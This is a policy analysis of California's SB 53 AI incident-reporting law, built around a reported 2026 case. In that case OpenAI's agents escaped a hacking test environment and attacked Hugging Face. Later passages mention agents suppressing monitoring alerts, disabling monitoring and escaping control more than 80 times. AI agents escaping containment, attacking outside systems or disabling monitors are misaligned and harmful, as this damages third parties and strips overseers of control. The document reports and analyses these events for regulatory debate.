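| What a developer must report | How the attack compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | No known theft of weights, death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but no injury is known |
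| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of event, but the damage was far below $1 billion |
| A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring | Possibly |

A CalMatters story carried by the San Diego broadcaster KPBS described the duty as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise. That leaves out the fourth kind, deception, which is the most likely to apply. Under the statute, deception counts only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

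OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they escaped. It could argue that the evaluation was meant to bring out dangerous behaviour, but a test of hacking isn't necessarily a test of whether agents will deceive their developer. The second condition, a material increase in risk, is harder to apply. The attack did limited damage, but it showed that the agents could get out of an isolated environment and attack a real company. OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether this met the condition, and a reasonable lawyer could have argued either side.

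A later discovery fits the fourth kind better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents had done this deceptively, and this had materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have had to tell California within 15 days. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

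The compute threshold is a separate obstacle. An incident counts only if it involves one of the developer's frontier models, so a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP could cause a disaster without triggering the duty. Two OpenAI models were involved in the attack, one of them unreleased, and OpenAI has apparently not disclosed the training compute of either. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, associates leading frontier models with about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). By that estimate, both models may well have been above the threshold, but McCandlish's disclosure about Claude suggests such estimates can be too high.

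McCandlish reportedly blamed the compute threshold for leaving the attack outside the rules, but California's own proposals focus mainly on the definition of an incident. In his September order, Newsom asked for recommendations to extend that definition to "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The governor's summary of the November recommendations also includes wider incident reporting but doesn't mention a lower threshold.

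Both explanations could be right, since an incident has to pass both tests. But lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would not have helped if the law still required a death or injury. A wider definition of an incident would have been enough on its own if the models were above 10^26 FLOP.

The EU's experience suggests that the definition of a serious incident matters more than the compute threshold. The EU's threshold is already 10^25 FLOP, yet OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests that uncertainty about what counts as a serious incident may partly explain why. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. The institute recommends interpreting the reporting duty in light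 of its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, one day after tracing it to its own agents, so California would have learned little from a formal report within 15 days that it couldn't read in the news. But a report in May on the earlier RubyGems incident might have given officials about two months to ask how OpenAI was containing its agents. That assumes OpenAI understood in May what had happened, which is not certain.

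### The suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November using laws written long before frontier AI. His complaint makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. Bonta says this broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that unsafe development and testing is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers a considerable number of people.

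Neither claim requires a death, $1 billion in damage or a model above 10^26 FLOP. Bonta can also use evidence from before the attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping while assuring the public that the tests were under strict control. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has worked extensively and openly to address the problem.

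OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though that figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Under SB 53's definition, a company could lose control of its agents dozens of times without having to report any of it to the state, as long as nobody was hurt and no model deceived the company in the way the law describes.

The suit asks for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, a defendant would owe only $200,000, though the court might count differently. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. These remedies could matter more than the penalties. An order to change its practices could require stronger containment, which SB 53 does not directly impose.

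General law has disadvantages too. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI did anything unlawful. A judge may decide that nuisance law doesn't fit an attack on a few organisations, or may have to work out what safe testing means without any standard from the legislature. Other developers won't know what the law requires of them until the court decides. The suit shows that the state has some power over conduct that SB 53 may have missed, but not that this power is a good substitute for clear rules.

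### Whether to replace the approach or repair it

Some people conclude from the first year that disclosure is too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that none of the state laws requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that in the past two years, each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own commitments or found ways around them. The state can't stop such a retreat under SB 53, though the public can read about it.

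On this view, even an instant report would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents had finished their attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Only duties that applied before the test, such as stronger containment or an outside check of the test environment, could have protected it.

Others would keep the focus on transparency. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie study calls SB 53 a critical first step but also recommends stronger evaluation.

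The record supports this second view on incident reporting. In 2025, California's legislators chose to limit some reportable incidents to those that caused harm. They could have kept a wider definition without requiring developers to get permission to train a model. The EU's law is more demanding but has the same fault, and a licensing law could too if it defined incidents badly. But a better definition would not answer the objection that companies choose their own level of safety.

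Several of California's recommendations easily fit the second view. They would make every loss of control reportable, cut the deadline for most incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and protect contractors and former employees who report problems. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, reports a 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks. None of these changes would stop a company from training or releasing a model.

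The wider definition matters more than the deadline, because a shorter deadline has no effect on incidents that nobody has to report. But if several companies each reported 80 incidents under the wider definition, Cal OES would have to find the few dangerous ones among hundreds of reports, many of them minor. A two-day deadline would produce incomplete reports. OpenAI needed four days after Hugging Face's disclosure just to identify its own agents, so the state would have to accept a short first notice and let the company add details later.

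Another fix would be to lower the compute threshold. Sacks objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP could burden smaller developers and help better-funded laboratories. This is a fair objection to lowering the threshold alone, since SB 53 gives every frontier developer some duties, whatever its revenue. It is less persuasive against Anthropic's proposal, which would cover only developers that also meet a test of revenue or research spending.

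Licensed verifiers could fit either view, depending on their job. If they only checked whether a company's reports were true and whether it followed its framework, they would strengthen disclosure. In his September order, Newsom asked, among other things, how verifiers could check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file. Some supporters of transparency would welcome these checks, because readers learn little from a report they can't trust.

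California's November recommendations go further, because licensed evaluators would check companies against the state's own minimum standards. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a company would have to prove that it was complying, and if it couldn't, a court could bar further development until it did. A company would not need permission to start, but after such an order it would be in much the same position as one waiting for a licence.

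This version could prevent some failures that a report would only record, but it would also bring back the risks of heavier regulation, including delay and dependence on a small group of experts. Wiblin warns that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. If the state required their approval before it had trained or recruited more of them, companies might wait months for an audit, or evaluators might rush the work.

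The way California pays for the system could add to the problem. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the state may fund CalCompute, its planned public computing cluster, with a surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors. At a hypothetical rate of 10 percent, a company would pay an extra $100,000 for a $1 million audit and an extra $500,000 for a thorough $5 million audit. A charge based on revenue could raise the same money without making careful auditing more expensive.
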